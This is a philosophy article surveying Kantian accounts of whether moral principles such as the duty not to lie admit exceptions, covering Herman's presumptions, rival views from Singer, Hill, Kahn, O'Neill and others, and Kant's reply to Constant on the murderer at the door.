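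Herman's main example is the human body, which matters morally because nobody can act without one. The duty's strict, top-level requirement is that people not reason about another person's body as they may about unowned objects, which they can use up, move or destroy to get what they want. Its lower-level requirements are to protect health, develop abilities and support those who need care. The strict requirement does not forbid every risk of injury, since people cannot learn some skills or play some sports without that risk.

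The lower requirements leave agents discretion, but Herman thinks morality still applies to how they use it. Richardson (2014) reports in *Barbara Herman's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* that she said an imperfect duty includes a requirement that the agent shape how he satisfies it. For instance, choosing how to help a friend is part of helping her well.

### What a promise requires

Herman holds that promising, which looks like a simple perfect duty to do what one has promised, has exempting conditions built in that cancel the default obligation. They cover disasters, threats to life, and trivial promises that turn out to have enormous effects. Suppose Sam promises to mind Mia's shop on Saturday, but his house floods on Friday night. Herman would say that his obligation has lapsed, so he has nothing to rebut.

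Herman treats them as part of ordinary moral literacy rather than as a list of exceptions to a rule. Someone who understands what promising is for can recognise a new kind of disaster without needing a list.

People can disagree about what promising is for, and Herman considers two answers. The first is that it lets people cooperate without depending on one another's altruism. The main danger is then that someone defects, so the parties should concentrate on preparation, performance and perhaps repair. The second is that a promise gives another person limited authority over what one does. The parties must then also act in good faith, and the recipient must not exploit the promise. On this view, breaking a promise and paying compensation is not as good as keeping it.

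The two answers have different implications for what Sam should do if he gets a better offer for Saturday. If promising is only a tool for cooperation, he might do nearly as well by sending someone equally competent. If he has given Mia authority over his Saturday, she decides whether a substitute will do. Both answers support the rule that people should keep their promises, so Sam cannot work out what to do from the rule alone.

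Herman thinks the parties often have to talk. She calls this "colloquy", a word lawyers use for the questions a judge asks to make sure a defendant is pleading knowingly and voluntarily. In her first example, a patient consents to everything at the start and then lies there while the dentist works in silence. If the dentist instead keeps telling her what will hurt and offers to numb the area, the pain may be no less, but she has a say throughout. Giving someone a puppy also calls for such a conversation, though giving a small birthday present does not.

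Now suppose Sam's mother is ill and there is a small chance he will have to go to her on Saturday. He could estimate the risk himself and decide it is fair to promise anyway. Or he could tell Mia, who may know of a way to cover for him and shares responsibility for the promise if she accepts the risk. Sam has discretion over how much to tell her and when to raise it again, so Herman concludes that the perfect duty contains something like an imperfect one.

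Mia has responsibilities too. If she learns that the road to the shop will be closed and doesn't warn Sam, she breaks no rule of promising, but Herman thinks her silence can still be wrong. Varden (2023), in *Barbara Herman, The Moral Habitat*, points to the same idea in Herman's discussion of gifts, where Herman argues that an act can be morally wrong without being impermissible. For example, giving a colleague a car violates nobody's rights but can make it very hard for the two to continue to relate as equals.

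Colloquy changes how a principle can give way. In the early essays, the agent judges alone whether she has a good enough reason to depart from a principle. With colloquy, Sam can ask Mia to release him, and if she does, he needs no further justification. This helps much less with lying, because an agent cannot consult someone about deceiving them and then do it, so the householder with a murderer at his door still has to decide by himself.

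### How duties reshape one another

One duty can also change how another must be met. Herman calls this consilience, borrowing the scientific term for independent lines of evidence converging on one conclusion. Dropping off a borrowed book on the way to visit a sick friend is not an example, since each duty would require the same thing without the other. Consilience is missing when a welfare office humiliates applicants with long waits and intrusive forms. In Herman's view, the office fails at beneficence as well as respect, because helping people properly includes respecting them.

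Herman's real-life example is a free healthcare clinic that began to offer financial counselling. Patients then made more use of the medical services, including prenatal visits and immunisations. Based on what the participants said, she prefers the explanation that the clinic was now supporting their economic independence as well as their health, which respected their agency more fully and so engaged it. Another explanation is that having two services made the trip more worthwhile.

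The rise in visits would fit either explanation, so Herman's reading depends on the participants' remarks. The example is also an easy one because money advice and medical care do not compete, except perhaps for the clinic's budget.

Consilience matters more where duties seem to conflict. Herman thinks the deeper question is whether the values behind the two duties are compatible, even if nobody can perform both duties today. If they are, people can reinterpret each duty in light of the other, and perhaps find a course of action they would not have found by considering either duty alone. After a flood, for example, a woman who takes in her neighbours can help them replace lost documents so that they are ready for public housing, and officials can give priority to people nobody has taken in. Herman does not prove that such a solution always exists. If the values turned out to be incompatible,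 she says, we would be stuck with trade-offs.

### What remains of the presumption

The later account keeps a fixed starting point for deliberation. In the 2014 draft, Herman says that perfect duties always prohibit a pattern of reasoning, such as going from "it would benefit me" to "so I will lie". This sets a default rule against lying, which can give way because perfect duties are "not exceptionless prohibitions on action-types".

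Because Herman no longer derives the rule from a failed maxim, she avoids Kahn's question of how general the maxim should be. She can also answer the paternalistic deceiver directly, by saying that he is substituting his own judgment for another person's on matters that are properly that person's to decide.

The draft also limits what can set a default rule aside. Agents may not depart from a rule just because the results would be better. They must show that following it in the circumstances would defeat the value that supports it. The murderer at the door is such a case, because truthfulness exists to make common reasoning possible and the murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty to do wrong. Herman concludes that the householder may lie. She denies that this is an exception to the duty, because the conversation lies outside its scope. This account gives the householder a clearer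 defence than her early essays did, because it undercuts the reason against lying.

Herman treats self-defence similarly. A person may resist an attacker to protect her standing as someone whom others may not control, and this reason would equally justify defending a stranger. Herman distinguishes this appeal to standing, "You have no right!", from the plea "Don't hurt me!"

Herman also keeps something like a burden of proof in the draft. Normally, people who do as duty requires are not responsible for the harm that follows. A doctor who refuses to kill one patient to save five others is not responsible for the five deaths. But someone who departs from a default rule takes responsibility for any resulting harm if she has judged wrongly. Herman hesitates over how far following a rule protects people from responsibility, because she doesn't want them to use it as an excuse to ignore what is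 obvious.

Herman goes further in *Duty and Deontology* (2024), where she says that the urgency of an imperfect element, such as protecting privacy, can sometimes require the violation of a perfect one, such as telling the truth or keeping a promise. She sees no reason to assume in advance that either element always dominates. Suppose Ana has told Ruth in confidence that she is pregnant, and a colleague asks Ruth whether Ana is. Any hesitation would give it away. The colleague is only curious, so the argument about the murderer does not apply to him. If protecting Ana's privacy is urgent enough, Ruth should lie. Herman's word "violation" suggests that the requirement of truthfulness still applies to Ruth and that she breaks it.

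This is hard to reconcile with Herman's earlier view that meeting people's needs, or even keeping them alive, never justifies violating someone's agency. That limit ranked agency above need in advance. On the later view, a woman who tricks a stranger out of the money for her friend's operation is not unjustified simply because helping is an imperfect requirement. She may still be unjustified. Herman insists that lives and limbs are not available for calculations of advantage, and the woman would have to explain how her trick is consistent with the value of the stranger's agency.

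Whether Ruth still faces a presumption depends on how we read the denial of a fixed order. It could mean that truthfulness and privacy start with equal weight, so neither has a presumption in its favour and Ruth must judge which matters more. Or it could mean that truthfulness holds until privacy becomes urgent. The second reading fits Herman's wording better, since she speaks of urgency and does not suggest that any concern for privacy is enough. It is also consistent with there being no fixed order, because a presumption determines only where deliberation starts.

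Even on that reading, Herman does not say how urgent a consideration must be. Appealing to the value of agency does not settle this, because truthfulness and privacy both protect agency. Her account therefore bars lying for private advantage absolutely, but where other moral considerations favour a lie, it sets a presumption against lying without a clear standard for rebutting it.

In her criticism of the 2007 book, Martin reads Herman as holding that anyone who treats a consideration as a possible reason for acting already represents it as a sufficient justification. Martin objects that people often choose to act on reasons they do not think particularly good. If Herman held this view, it would also make rebuttal hard to describe, because Ruth has to be able to treat Ana's privacy as a reason while still wondering whether it is good enough.

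### What reviewers accept and dispute

Reviewers of *The Moral Habitat* have raised few objections to the exceptions it allows. Ameriks quotes Herman's statement that "the strictness of perfect duties does not bar exceptions" and considers it common sense. He thinks worries about the murderer at the door are easy to answer once we know what truthfulness is for. Varden reports that Herman permits a lie when it does not undermine the end that the general ban on lying supports. In the draft, Herman had said that such cases fall outside the duty, but both reviewers describe them as exceptions.

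They differ more over how far the book departs from Kant. Herman calls her interpretation revisionary. Ameriks disagrees, arguing that she keeps the fundamentals of Kant's ethics and corrects readers who have relied too heavily on the *Groundwork* (1785). Vaccarino Bremner (2023), in *Critical discussion of recent work in Kantian ethics*, takes the word "revisionary" more seriously, noting that Herman adds duties Kant never named. One is a duty of due care, which requires people to avoid negligence in carrying out their other duties. But she thinks Kant's texts offer more support for some of Herman's main claims than Herman cites.

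Vaccarino Bremner's main doubt is about where duties come from. Herman thinks past attempts to derive them from the categorical imperative were ad hoc. She proposes that Kant's first principles work like his categories, the basic concepts, such as cause, that give order to experience. Vaccarino Bremner replies that Kant thought the categories needed rules for applying them. If duties are the corresponding rules in ethics, it seems philosophers could derive them after all, and the problem Herman hoped to avoid returns.

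Vaccarino Bremner also compares Herman with Jens Timmermann, who reads Kant as holding that we always know what is right and that only the choice of means is complicated. In one of Herman's examples, a man repays a friend's loan on time, but with a cheque after the banks have closed, although he knows that the friend needs the money that day. Herman sees this as a moral failure, while Vaccarino Bremner expects that Timmermann would call it a mistake about means. If Timmermann were right, much of what Herman puts in the lower part of a duty would belong to practical skill. Herman can answer that the man was more than clumsy, because he knew about his friend's need and didn't take it into account.

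In *Incompleteness and Moral Change*, a chapter of the book, Herman argues that there is no ideal or complete system of duties, and that individuals have an imperfect duty to speak up about faults in moral practice. Ameriks asks whom we can count on to do this, and whether the moral habitat is something we already live in or a distant goal. He also observes that her discussion of gifts and gratitude assumes people who are nearly equal. The same worry applies to colloquy. A cleaner whose employer asks to be released from a promise of a day off may agree because she is afraid of losing her job, in which case the conversation has given her little say.

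## Other Kantian accounts of principles, judgment and exceptions

Other Kantians also deny that moral principles work mechanically, but they disagree with Herman about cases where a principle, such as the one against lying, seems to require something terrible. Some think the rule has an exception. Others think the agent has misunderstood what the rule requires or what she is doing. On a recent account, the rule has no exceptions, but a person who breaks it can be blameless.

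### Moderate and radical defeasibility

A principle or reason is defeasible if something can defeat it in a particular case. *Defeaters and Practical Knowledge* (Bagnoli 2018) distinguishes a moderate view of defeasibility from a radical one. On the radical view, which is roughly Dancy's, a consideration counts in favour of an act in some contexts and not in others, so general principles cannot be a source of knowledge about what to do. On the moderate view, moral claims can also vary in force between deliberations, and nobody can list in advance everything that might defeat them, but principles can still guide reasoning.

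Saying something false is normally a reason for criticism, but it may be good play in a card game that involves bluffing. A radical concludes that a statement's falsehood is a reason against making it only in certain contexts. A moderate can reply that the principle against deceiving people still explains the difference, because the players have agreed to be bluffed.

All the Kantians discussed here are moderates in this sense. Hill (2007) defends their side with an analogy in *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles*. A park ranger drops a match and starts a fire. Someone who knows how careful the ranger is will call the dropped match the cause, while someone who thought the area was wet may say the cause was a year without rain. Both facts belong to a fuller explanation that includes causal laws. Likewise, either "she needs help" or "the doctor was out of town" may be the reason for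 stopping to help, depending on what the listener already knows, and the fuller explanation includes a general principle.

The analogy explains why people cite different facts as the reason, but not how the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another, which is what Dancy relies on. To explain that, Hill needs the background principles themselves, and he says only that it is too early to give up on finding them.

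### Rules that allow justified breaches

Marcus Singer developed a Kantian form of the question "What if everyone did that?" In *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), he distinguished moral rules from moral principles. A moral rule, such as the one against lying, holds generally, and anyone who breaks it needs a justification. The principle behind the rules is that what is right or wrong for one person is right or wrong for any similar person in similar circumstances. This principle has no exceptions, so a justification for breaking a rule must work for anyone in the same position.

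Sam's house flooded the night before he was due to mind Mia's shop. He can meet this standard because promising would survive if everybody with a flooded house stayed at home, so the flood justifies an exception to the rule and he does nothing wrong. A better offer would not meet the standard, because a promise would be worth little if people dropped it whenever something better came along.

Singer's account is close to Herman's presumptions, but she disqualifies self-interested reasons as a class, while his argument is based on what would happen if everyone in those circumstances did the same. His argument therefore depends on how people describe the circumstances, and like Herman he needs a way to exclude irrelevant details such as the borrower's stolen green bicycle.

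Allen Wood argues that moral rules have exceptions because human life is so complicated that any rule simple enough to be useful will fail in some cases. In *Lies*, Wood (2012) also questions whether the case of the murderer at the door fits the principles that Kant applies to it.

Wood's point about simplicity is hard to dispute. Parents who teach a child not to open other people's letters do not mention letters that might contain a bomb, and a rule that covered every such case would be too long to teach. But this may show only that the rule is crudely worded. There might still be an exceptionless principle, too complicated for anyone to state, that permits opening the suspicious letter. Wood's claim that every useful rule has exceptions also does not identify them, so an agent still has to find out whether she is facing one.

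### Who decides what the exceptions are

Hill answers that ideal legislators decide. He thinks people need shared moral rules about particular kinds of act, such as lying, assault and torture, which they teach one another and enforce informally. He takes from David Hume an account of how such rules can have exceptions and still be rules. The rule about promises can include clauses that release the promiser if the other person lets him off or if unforeseen circumstances undermine the point of the promise. It cannot have a clause for every occasion when breaking it would do more good, because it would then be only advice, and nobody could rely on others to keep it.

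Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, calls principles with built-in "unless" clauses hedged. He contrasts them with contributory principles, which state only what counts for or against an act. Hill's rules are hedged, and his legislators decide what the clauses say. Hill adapts these legislators from Kant's idea of a kingdom of ends, a community of rational people who make the laws they live under. They know the relevant facts, respect one another and set aside their personal preferences, but they still want to go on living, to be free to pursue their own ends and to avoid severe pain. They also think the worth of persons cannot be added together, so they cannot defend a rule by saying that two people are worth twice as much as one.

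Hill's legislators make rules for a world in which some people are ignorant, weak or malicious. He remarks that perfectly rational people might never lie to each other, but that lies and even killing are sometimes necessary to preserve other values. Legislators who want to go on living and know that there are murderers have good reason to let people mislead murderers. If the rule against lying includes that exception, a householder who lies to a murderer does no wrong.

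In Hill's own, harder example, a spy living among violent rebels must keep his cover to send the message that will foil their murderous plot. Keeping it means joining in as they mock a hostage. Respect for persons normally forbids treating anyone as worthless, but Hill finds it unclear that even Kant would have to condemn the spy. On Hill's approach, the legislators would have to consider the rule from the hostage's position as well as the spy's. The hostage might well accept a rule that allows some pretended contempt to save lives, but he would have more reason to object if the spy had to beat him.

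The legislators are imaginary, so the agent has to work out what they would accept. Hill (2007), in *Moral Construction as a Task*, describes this as reflection and discussion about which standards people have most reason to endorse, given certain basic values and the facts of human life. Two sensible people could do this and write different clauses, and Hill expects such disagreements.

An exception is part of the rule, so it is available to everyone, including people with poor judgment. This is a useful check on self-serving answers. Hill has good people ask whether their superior virtue can justify treating themselves as exceptions. Someone who wants a clause permitting lies "when I am sure it is for the best" has to consider how many people are wrongly sure of that.

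Kahn uses the universalization test to determine when general duties have exceptions. In *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests*, he compares general duties to back-of-the-envelope calculations. The categorical imperative has no exceptions, but deriving a general duty from it also requires premises about human beings that are only roughly true. For example, people can accomplish little unless others do what they say they will, and people are prone to make excuses for themselves. Someone who breaks a promise has therefore usually acted on a maxim that makes an unwarranted exception in his own favour. This supports a general duty to keep promises, but a particular promise-breaker may act on a maxim that passes the test.

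Kahn derives the duty to help others in a similar way. People continually take up projects they cannot complete alone, and they can universalize their maxims of relying on others only if they are willing to help in return. Someone who never helped anybody would therefore very probably have acted on an impermissible maxim at some point. The argument doesn't apply to the hero of *Le Petit Prince*, who lives alone on his planet, but Kahn doesn't regard him as a counterexample because the premises are about people who live in communities.

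The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls general duties provisionally universal, meaning that when we find an exception we must write it into the duty. Kahn replies that a general duty is the conclusion of an argument, so it makes no sense to edit it. If there are too many exceptions, we should discard it and argue again from better premises. The two approaches usually lead to similar results, since correcting the premises will usually produce a corrected duty. They differ more over a single exception, because Korsgaard thinks it calls for a revision, while Kahn expects general duties to have some exceptions.

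Kahn's proposal relies on the universalization test for exceptional cases, but the maxims in these cases are usually too narrow for the test to judge reliably. Korsgaard has argued that a maxim of lying to deceivers in order to thwart them can be a universal law. This is plausible for a murderer who pretends to be an old friend, but a murderer who openly states his purpose is not deceiving anyone, so the householder would need another maxim for lying to him. The more closely the householder fits that maxim to the case, the less significant it is that the maxim passes the test.

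Kahn's duties also do less than a presumption does. They serve mainly as evidence that a maxim is likely to fail, so an agent who has tested her maxim no longer needs them. Bagnoli objects that what she calls the proceduralist view fails to distinguish reasoning by default from reasoning by principles. Her objection also applies to Kahn's account, because a principle should help to explain why lying needs a justification, and a rough generalization about liars does not.

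### What judgment can change

O'Neill thinks principles are too indeterminate to settle most hard choices, so she does not need exceptions to explain them. As Dunn explains, she holds that practical reasoning can concern only types of action, such as flying to Paris, and not a particular flight on a particular day, because a particular action does not exist until the agent has performed it. A principle can therefore require or forbid a type of action, but the agent must use judgment to work out what to do.

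An agent usually has several principles to satisfy at once. A teacher who has to tell a student that his work is poor must be honest and kind to him and fair to the rest of the class. She may have to try several wordings before she finds one that satisfies all three principles. If she succeeds, she has not overridden any principle and has done nothing wrong. Nobody could work out her words from the principles alone, which is a strong reply to the charge that Kantian ethics is mechanical.

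Dunn uses the same distinction to answer the charge of rigorism, the complaint that Kant's ethics is too strict. He argues that even if certain types of action are right or wrong in themselves, we can still use judgment to choose which particular action of a type to perform. This answer works well for actions that morality requires, because there are many ways to help a friend, but badly for actions that morality forbids, because if lying is wrong as a type, a choice among several lies is no use. The householder can look for something to say that is neither a lie nor a betrayal, but once he runs out of ideas, he cannot use O'Neill's indeterminacy to decide which principle to leave unsatisfied.

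O'Neill also separates judgment about what to do from the appraisal of a situation. Vaccarino Bremner thinks that seeing bullying already suggests how to respond, and she argues that noticing something new can also change an agent's principles. She relies on Kant's distinction in the *Critique of Judgment* between determining judgment, which puts a particular case under a concept one already has, and reflective judgment, which looks for a new concept when existing ones do not fit the case.

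In her example, Marisol has dinner with her friend Lamar, who has just lost his job, and spends the evening talking excitedly about her own career. Her maxim is to share good news with a friend, which passes the universalization test. At first she misses Lamar's discomfort. When she notices it, she realizes that she has been bragging, and she gains a more specific understanding of what being a good friend requires. Her maxim gives way, but the duty of friendship stays in force and becomes more definite. She fell short of that duty at dinner, even though her maxim passed the test.

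New concepts can have the same effect on a whole society. Vaccarino Bremner mentions the term "sexual harassment", which women at Cornell University coined after comparing their experiences. A woman who had thought of her own behaviour as poorly contained rage could now see it as fighting back against a harasser. The new description undercuts the criticism of her behaviour by showing that it was never simply a loss of temper, not by making it an exception to a duty of self-control.

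This account also offers some help to people with a bad upbringing. Dancy thinks that moral education is the key and that for adults it is "probably too late". Vaccarino Bremner replies that principles and perception can correct each other. The idea of humanity can direct someone's attention to feelings she was taught to ignore, and what she then sees can change her understanding of what humanity requires.

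But redescription can also help people who want an excuse. Wilson's man who courts a rich relative describes his conduct as beneficence, and a liar may sincerely describe a lie as tact. Critical reflection may expose such mistakes, but no separate test distinguishes a better description from a convenient one. The householder can truthfully describe his act both as deceiving a visitor and as protecting a guest, and he still has to decide whether protecting the guest makes the deception acceptable.

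### Keeping the norm and exempting the liar

The default-and-exemption account leaves the rule as it is, while the accounts discussed so far revise it, limit what it settles or improve the agent's understanding of it. The philosopher Byeong D. Lee has worked with this account of responsibility in the theory of knowledge. *The epistemic ought-implies-can principle and the 'can' of freedom* (Lee, 2025) discusses it in connection with duties about what to believe, and *The ‘One Thought Too Many’ Problem and Reasons for Exemption* (Lee, 2026) brings reasons for exemption into Kantian ethics.

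The Kantian argument for applying the account to lying begins with four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Perfect and imperfect duties are both categorical.
2. An agent may fulfil an imperfect duty only in ways that break no perfect duty.
3. In some emergencies, an imperfect duty loses its latitude.
4. In some of these emergencies, the agent can fulfil the imperfect duty only by breaking a perfect one.

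The householder's friend needs help now, and only the householder can give it, so the duty to help requires him to lie. The second claim forbids the lie, but a defender of the default-and-exemption account restricts that claim to cases where the agent still has latitude, so neither duty takes priority here. If helping outranked honesty, honesty would bind people only if nobody needed help, and it would no longer be categorical. The householder therefore faces a real conflict and does wrong whether he lies or tells the truth.

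The account then separates doing wrong from being responsible for it. By default, anyone who breaks a moral norm is morally responsible, but a justifying reason can exempt them wholly or in part. For example, a woman who kills an attacker to save her life may be fully exempt, but one who uses excessive force against an attack that does not threaten her life remains partly responsible.

To see whether the householder has such a reason, we compare the wrongs. His lie would interfere with the murderer's ability to choose on the basis of true information. It would also violate what Kant called a right of humanity, since people depend on one another's word for most of what they know. But telling the truth would help the murderer kill someone, and killing is the most serious way to violate a person's status as an end. Lying is the lesser wrong, and the householder has no better alternative, so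 nobody can blame him for it. The lie is still wrong, and it is permissible only in the sense that he is blameless.

An exemption must be open to anyone in a relevantly similar situation, and its defenders must be able to answer other people's objections. The exemption depends on what the agent could reasonably believe at the time. If the man at the door turns out to be an unpaid creditor, the householder may still be exempt, provided he had good reason to think the man was a murderer.

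### Whether the exception has only moved

The account makes the exception apply to blame rather than to the norm, but the householder does not fit well among the people it excuses. Its defender compares moral norms with modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". The rule applies to everyone, but we do not blame small children who fail to follow it. A kleptomaniac with an irresistible urge to steal may also be free of blame. These people are exempt because they cannot do better. But the householder has full control of himself, thinks carefully and chooses what seems best.

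Suppose his sister could prevent the lie by answering first. If he were only a blameless wrongdoer, she would have a reason to stop him, just as she would with a kleptomaniac about to take a watch. But she ought to let him lie, and perhaps support his story. His reason therefore counts in favour of lying as well as against blaming him.

The defender can accept much of this. On this account, advising someone to choose the lesser wrong amounts in practice to permitting it. But the householder needs that advice before he speaks, and the norm against lying then no longer decides what he should do, so only the claim that every lie is wrong holds without exception.

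That claim still matters because it implies that something has gone morally amiss even when the householder has done his best, which gives him a reason for regret. It would be more convincing with an account of the moral remainder, since it is hard to believe that he owes the murderer an apology.

The account's defender also argues that we ask people who lie in exceptional cases to justify themselves, which would be hard to explain if the norm did not apply to them. This argument has some force against Herman's later claim that talking to the murderer falls outside the duty of truthfulness. It has no force against treating the norm as a presumption, because rebutting the presumption already means justifying the lie. Someone who treats the norm this way can therefore hold that the householder's lie is not wrong at all and explain equally well why he had to justify it.

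### Whether comparing wrongs is weighing

The exemption depends on judging that betraying the friend is worse than lying. The defender denies that this judgment ranks one norm above another, because it compares two acts in one situation. But a person who weighs prima facie duties in Ross's way also compares the acts and needs no fixed ranking of norms. So when every option is wrong, the two methods can lead to the same choice for much the same reasons.

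Some comparisons between wrongs need no weighing. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Lee argues that if two options are otherwise morally alike, an agent may choose the one that doesn't also break a special duty. The man may therefore save his wife, because failing to save her would involve the same wrongs as failing to save the stranger and would also break his special duty to her. The householder, however, has to judge whether lying or helping a murderer is more serious, because they are different wrongs.

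The account allows weighing only when the agent must choose between wrongs. The borrower who considers a false promise can go without the money, which wrongs nobody, so his need for money cannot make the false promise the lesser of two wrongs. This restriction rules out the ordinary selfish lie as firmly as Herman's early essays do. It fits self-defence less well, because a victim who lets herself be killed seems to wrong nobody, yet the account exempts her if she kills her attacker. A Kantian could appeal to a duty to preserve oneself, or admit that some exemptions do not depend on a conflict of duties.

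Once the comparison begins, however, a small difference is enough to exempt someone. When Ruth's colleague asks whether Ana is pregnant, Ruth is exempt if she has no better alternative to lying, even if lying is only slightly less bad than betraying Ana's confidence. A presumption against lying could require a clearer reason than that.

### The accounts compared

| Account | What gives way | What makes it give way | Does the agent still do wrong? |
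|---|---|---|---|
| Herman's early presumptions | The exclusion of an act from deliberation | A sufficient justification that does not rest on self-interest | No |
| Singer's moral rules | The rule | A reason that would justify anyone in the same circumstances | No |
| Wood's usable rules | The rule as people state it | A case too complicated for its simple wording | No, if the exception is genuine |
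| Hill's legislated rules | The rule, within its exception clauses | What ideal legislators would accept | No |
| Kahn's general duties | A rough conclusion about a type of act | A maxim that passes the universalization test | No |
| O'Neill's indeterminate principles | Usually nothing | Judgment normally finds an act that satisfies several principles | No, if the act satisfies them all |
| Vaccarino Bremner's reflective judgment | The agent's maxim, or her understanding of a duty | A feature of the situation that she had missed | She may have done before she revised it |
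| Default and exemption | Blame for breaking the norm | A justifying reason, such as the lack of any better alternative | Yes, but without blame if fully exempt |

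## Whether Kant's own texts allow principles to be rebutted

An account of exceptions can be Kantian even if Kant himself did not hold it. Kant seems to have rejected all exceptions, at least on lying. Readers who think he allowed them rely mainly on one paragraph of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he denies that duties can conflict but allows that their "grounds" can. Scholars cite Kant by the volume and page of the standard German edition, so 4:421 means volume 4, page 421.

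### What the *Groundwork* rules out

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant sorts his examples into duties to oneself and to others, and into perfect and imperfect duties. The most quoted evidence that perfect duties are strict is his remark, in a note to this passage (4:421), that a perfect duty allows no exception in favour of inclination. This definition is provisional, since he says in the same note that he has adopted the division only to arrange his examples and will leave a proper one to a later book.

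Its wording has also caused a dispute about imperfect duties. Wilson (2017), in *Balancing commitments*, reports that Hill takes Kant to imply that imperfect duties allow exceptions in favour of inclination, so a person may sometimes pass up a chance to help because she would rather do something else. Timmermann and Herman think that only other moral considerations can limit these duties. A later text supports their view. At 6:390 Kant writes that a wide duty gives no permission to make exceptions to one's maxim, but only to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love for one's parents limits love for one's neighbour. So Kant did think that one moral consideration could limit another, but his example involves two imperfect duties, and neither text settles whether a perfect duty can be limited in this way.

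At 4:424 Kant says that whenever people transgress a duty, they want the opposite of their maxim to remain a universal law but make an exception for themselves, or just this once, to suit their inclinations. This describes the borrower, who needs other people to keep their promises, but not a householder who lies to a murderer and would be glad for anyone in his position to do the same. A strict reader could reply that Kant is talking about every transgression, but this would only settle the matter if the householder transgresses a duty, which is the point in dispute.

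The command not to lie also appears near the start of the book, at 4:389, where Kant says that it binds all rational beings, not just humans. But a command can bind everyone and still have exceptions, as when a hospital forbids all staff to run in the corridors except to reach a patient in cardiac arrest. On the same page Kant says that moral laws require judgment sharpened by experience, partly to tell where they apply.

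Kant's other well-known examples don't help much either, because they usually set duty against self-interest. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), a prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against someone honest. Kant thinks the man would admit that he could refuse, even if he were not sure that he would. Honesty and protecting an innocent person both require him to refuse, and only his love of life opposes them. To find out whether a moral reason could rebut the principle against lying, we need a case where honesty endangers an innocent person.

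### Kant's answer in the murderer case

In 1797 Benjamin Constant wrote that a German philosopher had gone so far as to call it a crime to lie to a murderer who was pursuing our friend and asked whether the friend was hiding in our house. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to someone with a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

Kant replied the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (8:425–430). He accepted the view that Constant attributed to him, although he had not defended it in print before, as Timmermann (2025) points out in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*. Timmermann adds that neither Kant nor Constant mentions a door, and that the murderer and the man he questions could just as well have met in the street or inside the house.

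Kant also assumes that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no, and so cannot openly refuse to tell the pursuer. Timmermann explains this by supposing that the pursuer threatens to kill the householder too. Older versions of the case allowed refusal. Timmermann's *Introduction* (2025) to his book on the essay recounts Augustine's story of Firmus, a bishop who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers. Firmus told them that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and he kept to this under torture. Augustine realised that refusing to answer might give the man away if the messengers named the right place, so he suggested saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out".

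Kant answers that the person the murderer questions must tell the truth. He first rejects Constant's phrase "a right to the truth", arguing that truth is not a possession that one person can have a right to and another lack, and that the duty to be truthful applies whoever is listening. Kant concedes that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he thinks it would wrong mankind in general, because the liar does what he can to make people stop believing declarations, and all rights based on contracts depend on declarations.

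The friend may die as a result. Kant replies that harming someone is different from wronging him. The householder was not free to choose what to say, so if his truthful answer leads the murderer to the friend, the harm is an accident and the householder has wronged nobody.

Kant then argues that if things go badly, the liar is in a worse position than someone who told the truth. Suppose the friend has slipped out unnoticed. The householder says that the friend isn't in, and the murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant holds the householder legally responsible for the death. If the householder had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house. This is much harsher than Herman's later view of responsibility for departing from a default rule, because Kant's liar is responsible even for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

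One remark in the essay counts especially strongly against the presumption reading. Kant imagines asking a man whether he intends to tell the truth in the statement he is about to make. If the man isn't indignant, but asks to think about possible exceptions first, Kant calls him "already a liar (in potentia)", because he doesn't recognise truthfulness as a duty in itself. Someone who treats the principle against lying as a presumption also thinks that exceptions are possible.

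Herman could reply that the man in this example is being asked for an assurance, and that "it depends" is a bad answer even if some lies are justified, as it would be from a witness about to testify. But Kant's stated reason goes beyond assurances, since he says that the rule by its nature admits of no exceptions.

The essay also has a passage that may leave room for her view. Constant had said that a principle that seems impossible to apply may only need a "middle principle" to connect it with the facts. For example, the principle that people are bound only by laws they helped to make cannot apply directly in a large country, so it needs a middle principle that citizens may take part through representatives. Kant approves of this, but says that middle principles may only define more closely how a principle applies and may never make exceptions to it, because exceptions destroy its universality.

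Herman later claims that the conversation with the murderer falls outside the duty of truthfulness. This claim has the right form for a middle principle because it concerns what the duty covers and makes no exception to it. But Kant considers whether truthfulness has such a principle and concludes that it does not.

### Defences of the strict duty

Many admirers of Kant have tried to discount his 1797 essay on lying. H. J. Paton attributed it to bad temper and old age, and thought Kant had forgotten his own more lenient teaching. In lectures from the 1770s, Kant had allowed some untrue statements in extreme situations. Timmermann objects that Kant's theory had changed by 1797. In the 1770s Kant thought lying was wrong because it broke a tacit agreement to exchange information, and such an agreement can leave room for untruths, but in the 1790s he based the duty not to lie on what people owe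 to themselves.

Wood suggests that Kant's absolute statements are rhetorical exaggerations meant to improve his readers. Timmermann replies that Kant would then have been lying about lying. In a 1796 essay, Kant had classed it as a lie to present something as certain when one knows it is uncertain.

A more promising proposal is that the essay belongs to the philosophy of law. In a footnote, Kant sets aside the ethical question of what a liar owes to himself. Wright (2019), in *The Duty of Veracity*, therefore reads the duty as a legal one with a limited scope, and defends a modern version of it. Her example is an oil company's spokesperson who lies about the causes of global warming. She argues that the law may forbid lies that would undermine trust in experts, because people need that trust to make free choices and give informed consent. A householder's lie to a murderer does not threaten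 this trust, so her defence does not support Kant's conclusion that the householder must not lie.

Timmermann denies that the legal setting makes Kant less strict overall, because violating a legal duty is also morally impermissible and the footnote shows that Kant was just as uncompromising in ethics. He still finds the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate". The theologian Johann David Michaelis had already published it in 1750.

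Julius Ebbinghaus and Georg Geismann have defended the essay against its critics and against sympathetic readers who would revise it. But the strict duty not to lie has a better basis in the Doctrine of Virtue, the ethical part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. There Kant says that a liar throws away his dignity as a human being, and he notes that the Bible traces evil to the first lie rather than to Cain's murder of his brother. At 6:403 he says that a proof based on the harm lies do to others would establish a duty of benevolence rather than a duty of truthfulness.

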